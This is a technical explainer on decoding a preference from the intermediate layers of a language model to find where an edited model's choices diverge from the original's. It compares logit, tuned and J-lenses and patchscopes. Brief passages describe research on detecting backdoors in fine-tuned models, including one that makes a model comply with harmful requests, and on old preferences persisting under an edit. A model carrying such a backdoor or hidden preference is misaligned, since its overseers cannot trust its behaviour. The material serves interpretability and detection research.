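# Locating the layer at which an edited language model's preferences diverge from the original's

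## Edited preferences and where in the network they could change

Large language models make fairly consistent choices. A model asked to pick between two outcomes tends to pick the same one when someone rewords the question, but developers can train the model further until it picks differently. Further training of a finished model is called fine-tuning, and fine-tuning meant to change the model's choices is a preference edit. The original and edited models have the same layers in the same order but give different answers. Locating the edit means finding the layer at which their computations start to differ.

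In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made one such edit by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, to choose as a simulated citizen assembly would. A larger Llama model played the citizens, using profiles from United States census data (age, occupation, income, state and so on) plus a random party affiliation. Six citizens voted on each question, and each option's share of the votes became the probability that the edited model should give it. After two passes over 10,196 training questions, the edited model sided with the assembly's majority on 90.6% of 2,550 other questions, compared with 73.2% for the original model.

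So at least 17.4% of the test questions, about 440 of them, have a new answer, but this doesn't show what changed inside the network. The preference term in the training objective compares the assembly's votes with the network's output probabilities for the letters "A" and "B", so any internal change that moves those probabilities far enough would satisfy it. The method narrows the possibilities a little. Mazeika and colleagues froze the unembedding, the final matrix that turns the network's last vector into a score for every item in its vocabulary, so the change cannot be there. They also penalised moving the internal vectors away from the original's at every layer, but they computed this penalty on general instruction-following text, not on the preference questions. The penalty probably favours edits that leave most of the original processing intact, which might include the old preferences.

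A more precise edit would not help locate the layer where preferences changed, because changes in almost any layer could produce the same output. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a more precise edit of the same Llama model, which pushed the gap between the two options' scores toward the gap implied by a chosen attitude to risk. For a target value of 0.0045 on the risk parameter, the edited model's choices on new menus implied 0.00456, with a standard error of 0.000017.

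### Utilities from forced choices

Both experiments infer preferences from choices. Mazeika and colleagues show the model two short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "You receive a horse", ask which state of the world it would prefer, and allow only "A" or "B" as a reply. In most of their experiments, they ask each question ten times, with some randomness in the sampling, and swap the order of the options. A model without a clear preference often gives the same letter every time, whichever option it labels. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, and utilities that the researchers fitted after such averaging predicted unseen choices markedly better.

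The counts give a probability for each pair. To get from pairs to a single scale, Mazeika and colleagues fit a Thurstonian model, which gives every outcome a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ² and treats each choice as a comparison of two random draws:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the kayak has a mean of 1, the horse a mean of 0, and both a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose the kayak about 84% of the time. A good fit across hundreds of outcomes means that the choices are consistent enough for one ranking to summarise them, whether or not the model feels anything about the outcomes.

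For work on individual layers, a simpler quantity is often enough. This is the preference margin, the score of one option minus the score of the other. Researchers can read the margin directly at the output, but at earlier layers they have to decode it, for instance with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to a middle layer's vector as if the network stopped there.

### How the network arrives at a letter

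A transformer, the architecture behind these models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and usually an MLP, which processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector at each position instead of replacing that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at a token position the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the unembedding converts the sum at the final position into scores (logits), which are used to choose the output, "A" or "B".

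The additive design makes it at least mechanically possible for an old preference to survive in the middle layers. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream persists until a later layer deletes it, which a layer can do by adding its negative, and they saw hints of neurons and attention heads that do this. An edit could therefore leave a middle layer's contribution unchanged and have a later layer cancel it.

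The layers do not contribute independently to the total, however. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on a Columbia University website, describes the effect of adding a vector v to the stream at some layer. Every later layer then receives a different input, and because those layers contain non-linear steps, their outputs change in ways that no simple rule predicts, so the final state differs from the old sum plus v. The layer whose weights were edited may therefore be far from the layer where the preference visibly changes. For example, new weights in layer 5 could add a signal that has no effect on the margin until layer 20.

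### What fine-tuning alters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, turning a weight matrix W₀ into W₀ + ΔW with no restriction on ΔW. For large models, this takes a lot of memory and compute. To reduce this, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation in *LoRA*, which freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀. The layer then computes W₀x + BAx. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W₀. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. A developer can later merge BA into W₀, or subtract it to recover the original.

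Anyone who has the low-rank matrices B and A can reverse a LoRA edit, but this does not imply that the edited model still computes the old preference when it runs. Low rank restricts the form of the change within each weight matrix. It does not restrict which layers change, since a developer can attach the additions to all layers or to a few.

Studies of fine-tuning in general suggest different answers about which layers matter most. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how far the weights of OLMo2-13B, an open research model, moved during training on new tasks. The change was minimal in the early layers (about 0.05 on the paper's measure) and climbed steadily after the midpoint. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) froze part of Llama-3.1-8B and trained the rest toward preferred responses. Training only the bottom layers brought substantial gains,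 while training only the top layers brought limited ones. These results can both be true because the first concerns where weights move when all of them are free to, and the second concerns what a restricted set of layers can achieve. A small change in early layers may also have large effects in later ones. Neither result involves decoding a preference at any layer.

### Three hypotheses

Suppose the original model prefers the kayak and the edited model prefers the horse. Under *late override*, the middle layers of the edited model still compute a preference for the kayak, and something near the output reverses it. Under *mid-layer rewrite*, the middle layers now compute a preference for the horse, and the late layers pass it on much as they did before the edit. Under *changed readout*, the difference is in how information moves between token positions. The vectors at the words "kayak" and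 "horse" stay the same, but later positions, including the one where the answer forms, use them differently.

| | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late override | Both models alike, little preference to decode | Edited model still favours the kayak | Edited model's margin changes sign |
| Mid-layer rewrite | Both models alike, little preference to decode | Edited model already favours the horse | Margin grows or holds, with no reversal |
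| Changed readout | Both models alike | Option tokens alike in both models; a gap opens at the answer position once attention brings the information over | Gap remains at the answer position; option tokens still alike |

In an invented example, the original's margin for the kayak at the answer position is near 0 at layer 6, +2 at layer 18 and +3 at the output, layer 32. Under late override, the edited model's margins would be roughly 0, +2 and −3, and under mid-layer rewrite, roughly 0, −2 and −3. Changed readout could produce either series, depending on the layer at which the answer position takes in the options, so researchers have to decode at the option tokens as well to distinguish it. A clear gap between the two models in the early layers would fit none of the three descriptions as they stand. It would suggest that the edit changed how the network encodes the text of the options, and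 the Llama-3.1-8B result on bottom layers is a reason not to dismiss that possibility.

A real edit may combine these mechanisms. Training could weaken the old preference in the middle layers and leave the late layers to override what remains, or it could work one way on questions about policy and another on questions about kayaks. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) also distinguishes two kinds of late change. An edited model's late layers may produce the new answer even from the original model's middle-layer state, or they may need a state that the edited earlier layers have prepared. In OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, the late layers moved the margin toward the trained answer by more than three logits when given only the original's state. That result is evidence about mathematics, not values, but the distinction suggests a stricter version of late override, in which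 the late layers produce the new preference on their own. A late flip in the decoded preference does not prove that they did.

### Why the layer matters

An edited model's old preference might come back. If the middle layers still compute it and a change in the late layers reverses it, anything that damages that change could expose the old preference again. Fine-tuning the model later for an unrelated purpose might do this, as might compressing its weights to save memory. A thorough rewrite of the middle layers would leave no intact preference to expose. This is a conjecture, and the evidence for it so far comes from other settings.

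The closest support comes from *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, in which Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar. Each symbol in the grammar could expand in several interchangeable ways, and the researchers then fine-tuned the models on sequences that lacked half of those expansions. The models soon stopped producing the missing forms, but for orders of magnitude more training steps they still represented a missing form almost exactly like its permitted synonyms. The paper attributes this lag to two processes. A consistent gradient suppresses the behaviour in a time proportional to the inverse of the learning rate, while accumulated noise in the weight updates erodes the representation in a time proportional to the inverse square of the learning rate.

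The researchers found something similar in a small model that had learned English and French. When they fine-tuned it on English alone, it almost stopped writing French in well under 100 steps. The model recovered French immediately if they put French back into the training data before its representations had drifted, but relearned it much less readily once the drift had begun.

These findings may not carry over to preferences between outcomes, since none of them involves such a preference. Also, in the grammar experiment, Luo and colleagues measured the representations at the top of the network, after the final normalization. Their result shows that suppressed material can persist and return, but it can't show whether a middle layer holds something that later layers reverse. The models could still interpret the missing forms in context, and an edited model could keep the corresponding ability,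 such as representing what a kayak is, under any of the three hypotheses.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) objects to the picture of an old core under a new surface. It argues that fine-tuning updates the same parameters that encode the model's knowledge and skills, so it produces a different policy instead of hiding the old one, and that believing otherwise encourages wishful thinking about reversibility. The premise about parameters is sound, at least for full fine-tuning, but it does not settle the matter, because an update to every parameter can still leave the middle-layer vectors for a given question nearly unchanged. Late override also requires only that some layers still compute one older preference, not that a whole core remains untouched.

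A direct test would be to take several edited models that give the same answers but whose decoded preferences diverge from the original model's at different layers, give them all the same further training, and count how many of each model's answers revert.

### Decodable and used

The predictions above concern what researchers can decode from a layer, but a network may carry information that doesn't affect its answer. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple functions that predict a quantity from a layer's vector, to recover utilities from hidden states. The probes worked better in larger models and at greater depth, which the researchers take as a sign that the models represent utilities internally. But a probe can succeed without detecting utilities. If a model dislikes most harmful tasks, a probe that detects only a task's topic will predict the model's choices quite well.

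In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict how much two models favoured various tasks. The predictions had correlations of about 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B, and in both models they beat a baseline that used a separate text encoder. In Gemma, the researchers added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. The probability that the model chose the first task rose from about 0.01 under strongly negative steering to about 0.99 under strongly positive steering, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. The same kind of intervention produced no comparable swing in Qwen, even though the probe had predicted better there, so a high correlation does not guarantee that a probe's direction influences the model's choices. Qwen may still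 use the information, since the researchers suspect that its architecture responds differently to steering at a single layer.

In the case of late override, finding the old preference in the edited model's middle layers would show only that it can be decoded there. The late layers might not use it, with the new answer arriving by another route, or they might take it as input and invert it. An intervention could distinguish these possibilities. If the late layers invert the old preference, strengthening the preference for the kayak at layer 18 should push the final answer further toward the horse. If they don't use it, the intervention should make no difference.

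The best layer for decoding preferences may be the wrong layer for steering them. In Gemma, steering had its strongest effect at layer 23 and little effect outside layers 17 to 26, while the probe generalised best at layer 32.

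## Reading a preference from an intermediate layer with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The three hypotheses differ in what the middle layers compute, so testing them requires a way to turn a middle-layer vector into a preference. The simplest is the logit lens, which needs no training and follows from the way layers add to the residual stream. Let h be the vector at some layer, and let r be the sum of everything the later layers add to it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the model's output scores as

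logits = LayerNorm(h + r) W_U

where LayerNorm is the final normalization, which brings the vector to a standard size, and W_U is the unembedding. The logit lens sets r to zero:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) W_U

To get a preference from the resulting scores, researchers need only two of them. The score for a token is the dot product of the normalized vector, z, with that token's column of the unembedding, u. Turning scores into probabilities involves a constant that depends on the whole vocabulary, but Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, point out that this constant cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. The preference margin at a layer is therefore a single dot product:

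margin = z · (u_A − u_B)

The option direction is u_A − u_B. A margin of +2 makes "A" about 7.4 times as likely as "B", or 88% likely if the model can give only those two replies.

In Llama and Qwen models, a layer can shrink the margin without writing anything along the option direction if it lengthens the vector in other directions, because the normalization divides the vector by its length (up to a constant). Chlenski and colleagues derive this as an indirect effect of any change to the residual stream. Lengthening the vector cannot change the margin's sign, however. A fall from +3 to +2 between two layers is therefore weak evidence that anything opposed the preference, while a change from +3 to −2 means that some layer wrote against it in the coordinates the unembedding uses.

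### Where the logit lens came from

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the logit lens by applying GPT-2's output matrix to the vectors from its 48 layers. The early layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind. By the middle of the network, the top guesses were often sensible, and the later layers refined them. After "model with 175", for example, the lens gave "million" before the model finally predicted a comma (the actual text continued with "billion").

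Nothing in the architecture guarantees that the output matrix can decode intermediate vectors. For example, nostalgebraist imagines a network that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at every layer. The rotations would preserve all the information, but applying the output matrix to the intermediate vectors would give meaningless results. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't work like this. Each layer adds to its input, so leaving the coordinates alone is easy to learn, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. These reasons suggest that neighbouring layers use similar coordinates, but the coordinates could still drift gradually across the network.

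The lens can also miss information in the network. In one of the post's examples, the prompt repeats a phrase about plasma and stops where the word "plasma" should come again. GPT-2 predicted the word correctly, but the lens ranked it low at that position until the very last layers, so the network must have kept the word available somewhere. Similarly, a margin near zero at layer 18 could mean that the model has no preference yet, or that it has one in a form the unembedding doesn't decode. A model might form a preference for the kayak before it links the kayak to option A, and then the margin between the letters would appear later than the preference. Decoding the words "kayak" and "horse" as well as the letters would be one way to check.

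### Bias, echoes and drift

Belrose and colleagues tested the logit lens on newer models and found that it often failed. In their GPT-Neo-2.7B example, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read rather than a plausible next token.

They also measured the lens's bias by comparing the average probability it assigned to each vocabulary item at a given layer with the average probability the model assigned to that item at its output. The KL divergence between these two sets of averages, which would be zero if they were identical, was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, the same measure gives 0.0068 bits between the outputs of two Pythia models, one with 75 times as many parameters as the other.

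Swapping the order of the options removes a constant bias from preference margins, so the bias does less damage than you would expect from these numbers. Suppose the lens adds 3 to the margin for "A" at some layer whatever the question, and the model prefers the kayak by 2. The decoded margin for "A" is 5 when the kayak is option A and 1 when the horse is. Half the difference is 2, the true preference. This only works if the bias is the same in both orders.

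Drift is harder to remove. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of the residual stream at different layers of Pythia 12B and found that it grows less similar as the layers get further apart. It often changes sharply at the last layer, whose output the unembedding is trained to decode. A few coordinates also have very large variance at some layers but not others. The logit lens applies the unembedding to vectors from every layer as though they came from the last one.

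### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both bias and drift by translating each layer's vector before decoding it:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b, a pair that Belrose and colleagues call a translator. The vector b approximates the average of the updates that the logit lens drops, and A converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. Training starts from the identity (A changes nothing and b is zero) and adjusts the pair to minimise the KL divergence between the model's actual output distribution and the decoded one, while the model stays frozen. A full set of translators takes under an hour to train on one machine with eight GPUs.

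The translator is trained to predict the model's own output rather than the true next token, because training on true labels could teach it things that the model had not learned. Likewise, a translator trained to predict the citizen assembly's votes from the original Llama model's vectors might succeed because the vectors contain a lot of information about each option. The original model would then appear to hold the assembly's preferences before anyone had trained it to.

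A toy case with two coordinates and no normalization shows that translation can reverse the preference decoded from the same state. Let the option direction, kayak minus horse, be (2, −1), and let the vector at some layer be (1, 3). The logit lens gives a margin of 2×1 − 1×3 = −1, a preference for the horse. Suppose this layer stores its two coordinates in the opposite order from the last layer. The correct translator swaps them, which turns (1, 3) into (3, 1), and the margin becomes 2×3 − 1×1 = +5, a clear preference for the kayak.

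If the later layers only swap the coordinates back, the model's output margin is also +5. The logit lens would then show −1 in the middle and +5 at the end, which looks like a late override even though no layer reversed a preference. Decoding the original model in the same way can help catch this error if the change of coordinates was there before the edit, because both models should then show the same false reversal. This check doesn't help if the edit itself changed the coordinates.

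On ordinary text, the tuned lens usually predicts the output better than the logit lens, especially before the last few layers. *Darkness Visible* (2026) decoded 204,800 tokens at every layer of a 12-layer model and counted how often the top prediction was the correct next token. At the first layer, the logit lens was correct 3.0% of the time and the tuned lens 9.0%. At the seventh layer, the figures were 10.8% and 19.0%. At the last layer, both lenses were correct 39.0% of the time.

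There is also some evidence that the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens's output, erased each one from the vectors of Pythia 410M and measured how much the model's own output changed. At layer 18, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. But a translator is a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed offset), so it can't reproduce the non-linear processing in the layers it skips. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives an example involving attention heads, which copy information between positions. A head gets a low score with both the raw lens and the tuned lens if its output makes the answer more likely only after a later MLP has processed it. Both lenses could miss an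 edit in an early layer for the same reason.

### Which lens to use on which model

Researchers comparing two models have to choose an unembedding and a translator for each, and these choices can create an apparent difference between the models or hide a real one.

Mazeika and colleagues froze the unembedding of the Llama model they edited, so the original and edited models share it. Full fine-tuning can change the unembedding, and the results then depend on which one researchers use to decode. Suppose that an edit changes only the unembedding, reversing the option direction from (2, −1) to (−2, 1). If researchers decode each model with its own unembedding, the two models' margins have opposite signs at every layer, including the first. If they decode both with the original's, the margins agree at every layer, including the last, even though the models give different answers. Both results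 describe the edit correctly. Decoding both ways takes little compute, and the gap between the edited model's two margins at the last layer shows how much of the change lies in the unembedding.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on, in fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They use the original model's unembedding and lenses throughout, mainly because the original's unembedding is the conservative choice, since it doesn't create new signals. Using the original's lenses also saves computation, because one set works for every model fine-tuned from the same original.

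Sharing translators makes sense only if fine-tuning leaves the coordinates of the middle layers roughly unchanged. Belrose and colleagues tested this with Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. They trained one lens on Vicuna and another on LLaMA, then used both to decode Vicuna, with Vicuna's unembedding in each case. On RedPajama, an open replication of LLaMA's training text, LLaMA's translators increased the divergence from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte compared with Vicuna's own. On Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly.

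This supports sharing a lens between an original model and its fine-tuned version, but only on average across all tokens in ordinary text and chat. An edit may alter a single token, the "A" or "B" at the end of a forced choice, which would barely change an average over whole documents. A better test would use the preference questions themselves, with option pairs on which the two models still agree.

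The alternative is to train a separate lens on each model, which predicts each model's output most accurately but could hide a late override. In the toy case, a middle layer has the same coordinates as the last layer and the vector (3, 1), which gives a margin of +5 for the kayak. The original model's later layers leave this vector alone. The edited model's later layers multiply it by −1, a late override by construction, so the output margin is −5 and the model chooses the horse. A translator trained to predict the edited model's output would also learn to multiply by −1. It would then decode the middle layer as −5, and the old preference would disappear from the results.

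The translator cannot avoid this mistake, because multiplying by −1 is a change of coordinates, just as the swap was. The training objective does not distinguish a preference that is stored differently from one that later layers reverse. A lens trained on the original model would give +5 here, but it could make the opposite mistake if the edit had changed how the middle layer stores its contents.

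The severity of the problem depends on the text used to train the lens. Ordinary web text contains few forced choices between outcomes, so an override that acts only on such questions would contribute almost nothing to the loss, and the translator probably wouldn't learn to reproduce it. The risk is greater if researchers train the lens on preference questions to try to improve it, or if the edit changed how the late layers process text in general.

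### The J-lens

The tuned lens can also hide intermediate steps in an unedited model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared it with a newer method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, using prompts that required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to take an unstated intermediate step. For one prompt, the model had to think of Mars before answering "red". With the J-lens, the middle layers gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". With the tuned lens, the top token was "red" from 38% of the way through the network onward, and "Mars" appeared in some layers but at lower ranks.

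The J-lens replaces the later layers with a matrix that describes their average effect. If someone nudges the vector at a middle layer, the final vector moves too, and the Jacobian is the matrix of these responses, one entry for each pair of coordinates. It differs from prompt to prompt because the layers are non-linear. Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand prompts, and over the effects on the current position and all later ones, to get one matrix J per layer:

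JLens(h) = softmax( W_U norm(Jh) )

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When J is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. The tuned lens also has a matrix for each layer, but that matrix is trained to match the model's output, so it can use anything in the vector that correlates with the answer. The J-lens measures how the output changes when the vector changes.

This removes part of the problem for an edited model. The table extends the toy case to a second kind of override, in which the edited model's late layers add the fixed vector (−5, 0) to their input. That turns (3, 1) into (−2, 1), and the output margin is again −5. Both overrides apply to all text, so a lens fitted to the edited model would learn them.

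| Decoder applied to the middle-layer vector (3, 1) | Late layers multiply by −1 | Late layers add (−5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, or a lens fitted to the original model | +5 | +5 |
| Tuned lens trained on the edited model | −5 | −5 |
| J-lens fitted to the edited model | −5 | +5 |

The J-lens still shows the old preference in the second case because adding a fixed vector doesn't change how the output responds to a small change, whereas the tuned lens absorbs the vector into b. This may matter in practice, since Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b, which is the same for every input. In the first case, the override doesn't show up in the J-lens either. So it is safer to fit a J-lens to the original model, at least if the edit didn't change the middle layer's coordinates. These results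 cover only two coordinates, and a real override could be non-linear and specific to certain questions.

In Gurnee and colleagues' tests on six types of prompt with a known intermediate concept, the J-lens recovered that concept most often, followed by the logit lens and then the tuned lens. On the prompts that required several steps, removing the J-lens's direction for the concept also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. However, the tuned lens predicts the model's next token best at every depth, and the J-lens predicts it worst through most of the network. A lens's accuracy at predicting the output is therefore a poor guide to whether it will reveal a preference that the output contradicts.

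Most of that evidence concerns facts, arithmetic and wordplay, but one experiment involved preferences. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and lower food costs, then wrote the beginning of its answer so that it picked the option it liked less. Immediately after that choice, "BUT" scored highly in the J-lens, much more so than in the base model (the version before chat training) given the same text, or when the answer stated the preferred option. In 88% of cases, the model still argued for the option it had been given. Lenses can evidently pick up signs of a preference that the output doesn't express. However, this does not demonstrate a late override, because the researchers supplied the contrary answer themselves and no layer had to reverse anything. The sign was also a word of objection, which a margin between the two options might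 not have shown.

Like the other two lenses, the J-lens works with single tokens, so it suits the letters "A" and "B" better than options described in a sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the J-lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5. After that, all three lenses converge on the next token. An override in the last few layers would therefore appear as a difference between the J-lens reading at the end of the informative range and the model's output.

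### Patchscopes

A patchscope takes a vector from one run of the model, substitutes it for a vector in a separate, neutral prompt, and lets the model continue. The neutral prompt typically asks the model to repeat a word, so the output serves as a description of the vector. A patchscope runs the model's actual later layers, including their non-linear steps, whereas the tuned lens replaces those layers with a matrix and the logit lens skips them.

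Petrowitsch and colleagues used patchscopes to describe the difference between two models. They averaged the difference between the original's and the fine-tuned model's vectors over 10,000 ordinary texts, at each of the first five tokens. They then inserted each average at the middle layer while running three repetition prompts, and recorded the most likely next tokens. The strength of the insertion affects the result and no value is obviously correct, so they kept the results for 30 strengths at each of the five positions, giving 150 lists of tokens per model.

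For a preference, researchers could insert the vector from the end of a kayak-or-horse question into a neutral prompt and see whether the model produces "kayak" or "horse". The neutral prompt could reveal the old answer if the edited model's late layers reverse preferences only when they detect a question about preferences. If they reverse preferences in every context, the patchscope would give the new answer and miss the old one, as would a tuned lens trained on the edited model. Running the original model's later layers on the edited model's vector would avoid this, but that is already a form of cross-patching.

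### When the raw lens does better

The tuned lens predicts outputs better than the older logit lens, but in several tests from 2026 the logit lens was as good or better for particular purposes. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used both to choose a layer for steering, which means adding a direction to the residual stream to change the model's answer. For five families of factual and word tasks on Gemma-2-2B, Billa steered at each of the 26 layers to find the best one, then checked whether the layer where each lens was most accurate was close to it.

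The logit lens picked a layer with at least 99.7% of the best possible effect in four families. The tuned lens did so only in geography, the one family the logit lens got wrong. For analogies, the tuned lens picked a layer three steps too early, where steering had 8% of the best effect, and for arithmetic its choice slightly reduced the probability of the target answer. According to Billa, the logit lens does better because it applies the model's own unembedding to the added direction, as the model itself does, without a learned correction. This assumes that the remaining layers leave the direction mostly intact, which is plausible here because the best layers were all between 22 and 24.

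Billa still recommends the tuned lens for finding where a concept first emerges. On Gemma, the logit lens had zero accuracy in all five families for the first 16 layers. Yet at layer 5, a small non-linear network trained on the same vectors recovered the answer about 91% of the time for sequences such as days of the week. The tuned lens detected emergence two to five layers earlier than the logit lens, but did not close the gap with the network.

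Results elsewhere are also mixed. *LatentLens* (2026) decoded the vectors that represent parts of an image inside a language model. The tuned lens gave a larger share of interpretable results than the logit lens for one combination of language model and image encoder (by 1.8 percentage points) and a smaller share for the other three. When Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded differences in activations, replacing the logit lens with the J-lens helped reveal backdoors that produced a fixed reply or brought up a particular topic, but did not help reveal one that made the model comply with harmful requests. That backdoor is the closest of the three to a preference edit, since it changes which requests the model will accept and no single word describes the change.

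None of these studies compared the lenses on a model with edited preferences, but Billa's results suggest how much the choice of lens could matter. If a tuned lens shifts the first sign of a preference by two to five layers in a 26-layer model, it could also shift the layer at which an edited model appears to diverge from the original by a similar amount. Using the tuned lens on one model and the logit lens on the other could produce a gap of that size even without an edit.

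## Comparing the original and the edited model layer by layer

Researchers can apply the same lens to both models, follow a preference through each network, and look for the layer where the models' preferences diverge. The comparison has five steps.

1. Choose pairs of options that the two models rank differently, such as the kayak and the horse, plus some control pairs that both models rank the same way.
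2. Give both models identical prompts, with each pair in both orders.
3. At every layer, decode the margin of "A" over "B" at the answer position, the last token before the reply.
4. Subtract the margin when the kayak is option B from the margin when it is option A, and halve the result. This turns a margin for a letter into a margin for the kayak.
5. Subtract the edited model's margin from the original's to get the gap at each layer.

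*Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) used a similar design to study how models handle negation and permission. The two prompts in each of its 278 pairs had the same two candidate answers and differed only in an operator, such as a negation. Deng subtracted one prompt's margin from the other's, which removed the effects of wording and of how common each answer word is, and then compared base models with their chat-trained versions.

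### Choosing the pairs

Selecting flipped pairs guarantees a gap at the output, but some of those pairs may have flipped by chance. If the original model rates two options almost equally, any small change to its weights could reverse the answer. Answers to such questions are also less reliable even without an edit. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, position bias mainly affected menus whose two options were close in utility. It is safer to use pairs with a clear margin in both models. Choosing the pairs with one wording of the question and decoding them with another also helps, since a chance flip is less likely to appear under both.

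Control pairs help check the lens. If both models prefer the kayak to a broken umbrella by the same margin at the output, their margins should probably be similar at earlier layers too. If the margins diverge in the middle layers and then converge, the edit may have changed how those layers store information, which makes the gaps on the flipped pairs hard to trust. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, seem to have found such a shift in fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B. Replacing the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's, even along directions unrelated to the fine-tuning, disrupted the fine-tuned model. They attribute this to a large divergence between the two models' representations.

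### Balancing the order

The previous section used order balancing to remove a lens's bias, but the model itself may also favour a letter. Suppose the bias of 3 toward "A" in that example came from the model, so its margins for "A" were in fact 5 and 1. It would then choose the kayak 99% of the time when the kayak is "A" and 27% when it is "B". The average is 63%, compared with 88% if the model had no letter bias. Averaging the choices therefore makes the model look closer to indifference than it is, whereas averaging the margins still gives the correct margin of 2 for the kayak.

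*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found this compression in records of models choosing between texts. The order of the texts decided about 42% of the items, and because the models saw every pair in both orders, this pulled their choice shares toward one half. If researchers looked only at choices, an edit that only weakened a model's letter bias would therefore seem to strengthen its preferences. The order bias was also unstable, with one GPT-3.5 selector picking the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day.

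Pooling answers can hide the bias completely. If a model answers "A" in both orders on half the questions and "B" in both orders on the other half, it uses each letter equally often, but its answers don't depend on what the options say. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) separates how often the chosen option flips when the order changes from how unevenly those flipped answers are split between the letters. The two seem to have different causes. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a result from 41 model checkpoints and 12 benchmarks in which the flip rate followed accuracy and uncertainty, while the unevenness followed the model's estimated bias toward particular letters.

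The same paper describes a correction called PriDe that takes less computation. It estimates the letter bias from a few reordered questions and removes it from the rest. Running both orders of every question is better for a layer-by-layer comparison, because the bias can vary between questions and between layers. Running both orders also gives the letter bias at that layer, which is half the sum of the two margins for "A", here (5 + 1)/2 = 3. Comparing this value across the two models shows whether the edit changed the bias.

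### The divergence layer and the commit layer

The following invented example has eight layers. The original model prefers the kayak, and each edited model prefers the horse.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's margin | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Late override: edited model's margin | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
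| Late override: gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 5 | 6 |
| Mid-layer rewrite: edited model's margin | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −2.5 | −3 | −3 |
| Mid-layer rewrite: gap | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The divergence layer is the first layer at which the gap reaches half its final size. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) used this rule for the gap in accuracy between two kinds of prompt given to one model, but it works just as well for the gap in margins between two models. The final gap is 6 in both cases, so the threshold is 3. The late override crosses it at layer 7, and the mid-layer rewrite reaches it at layer 4.

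The commit layer, which comes from Deng, depends only on the edited model. It is the last layer at which the decoded preference has the opposite sign from the output. Under late override, the commit layer is layer 6, where the margin is still +1. Under mid-layer rewrite, it is layer 2.

The divergence layer can be late even without a late override. Suppose the edit removed the old preference from the middle layers without replacing it, so the edited model's margins are 0 through layer 6, then −2 and −3. The gap grows slowly as the original model forms its preference, then jumps to 5 at layer 7, so the divergence layer is again 7. But no layer of this edited model favoured the kayak, and it has no commit layer.

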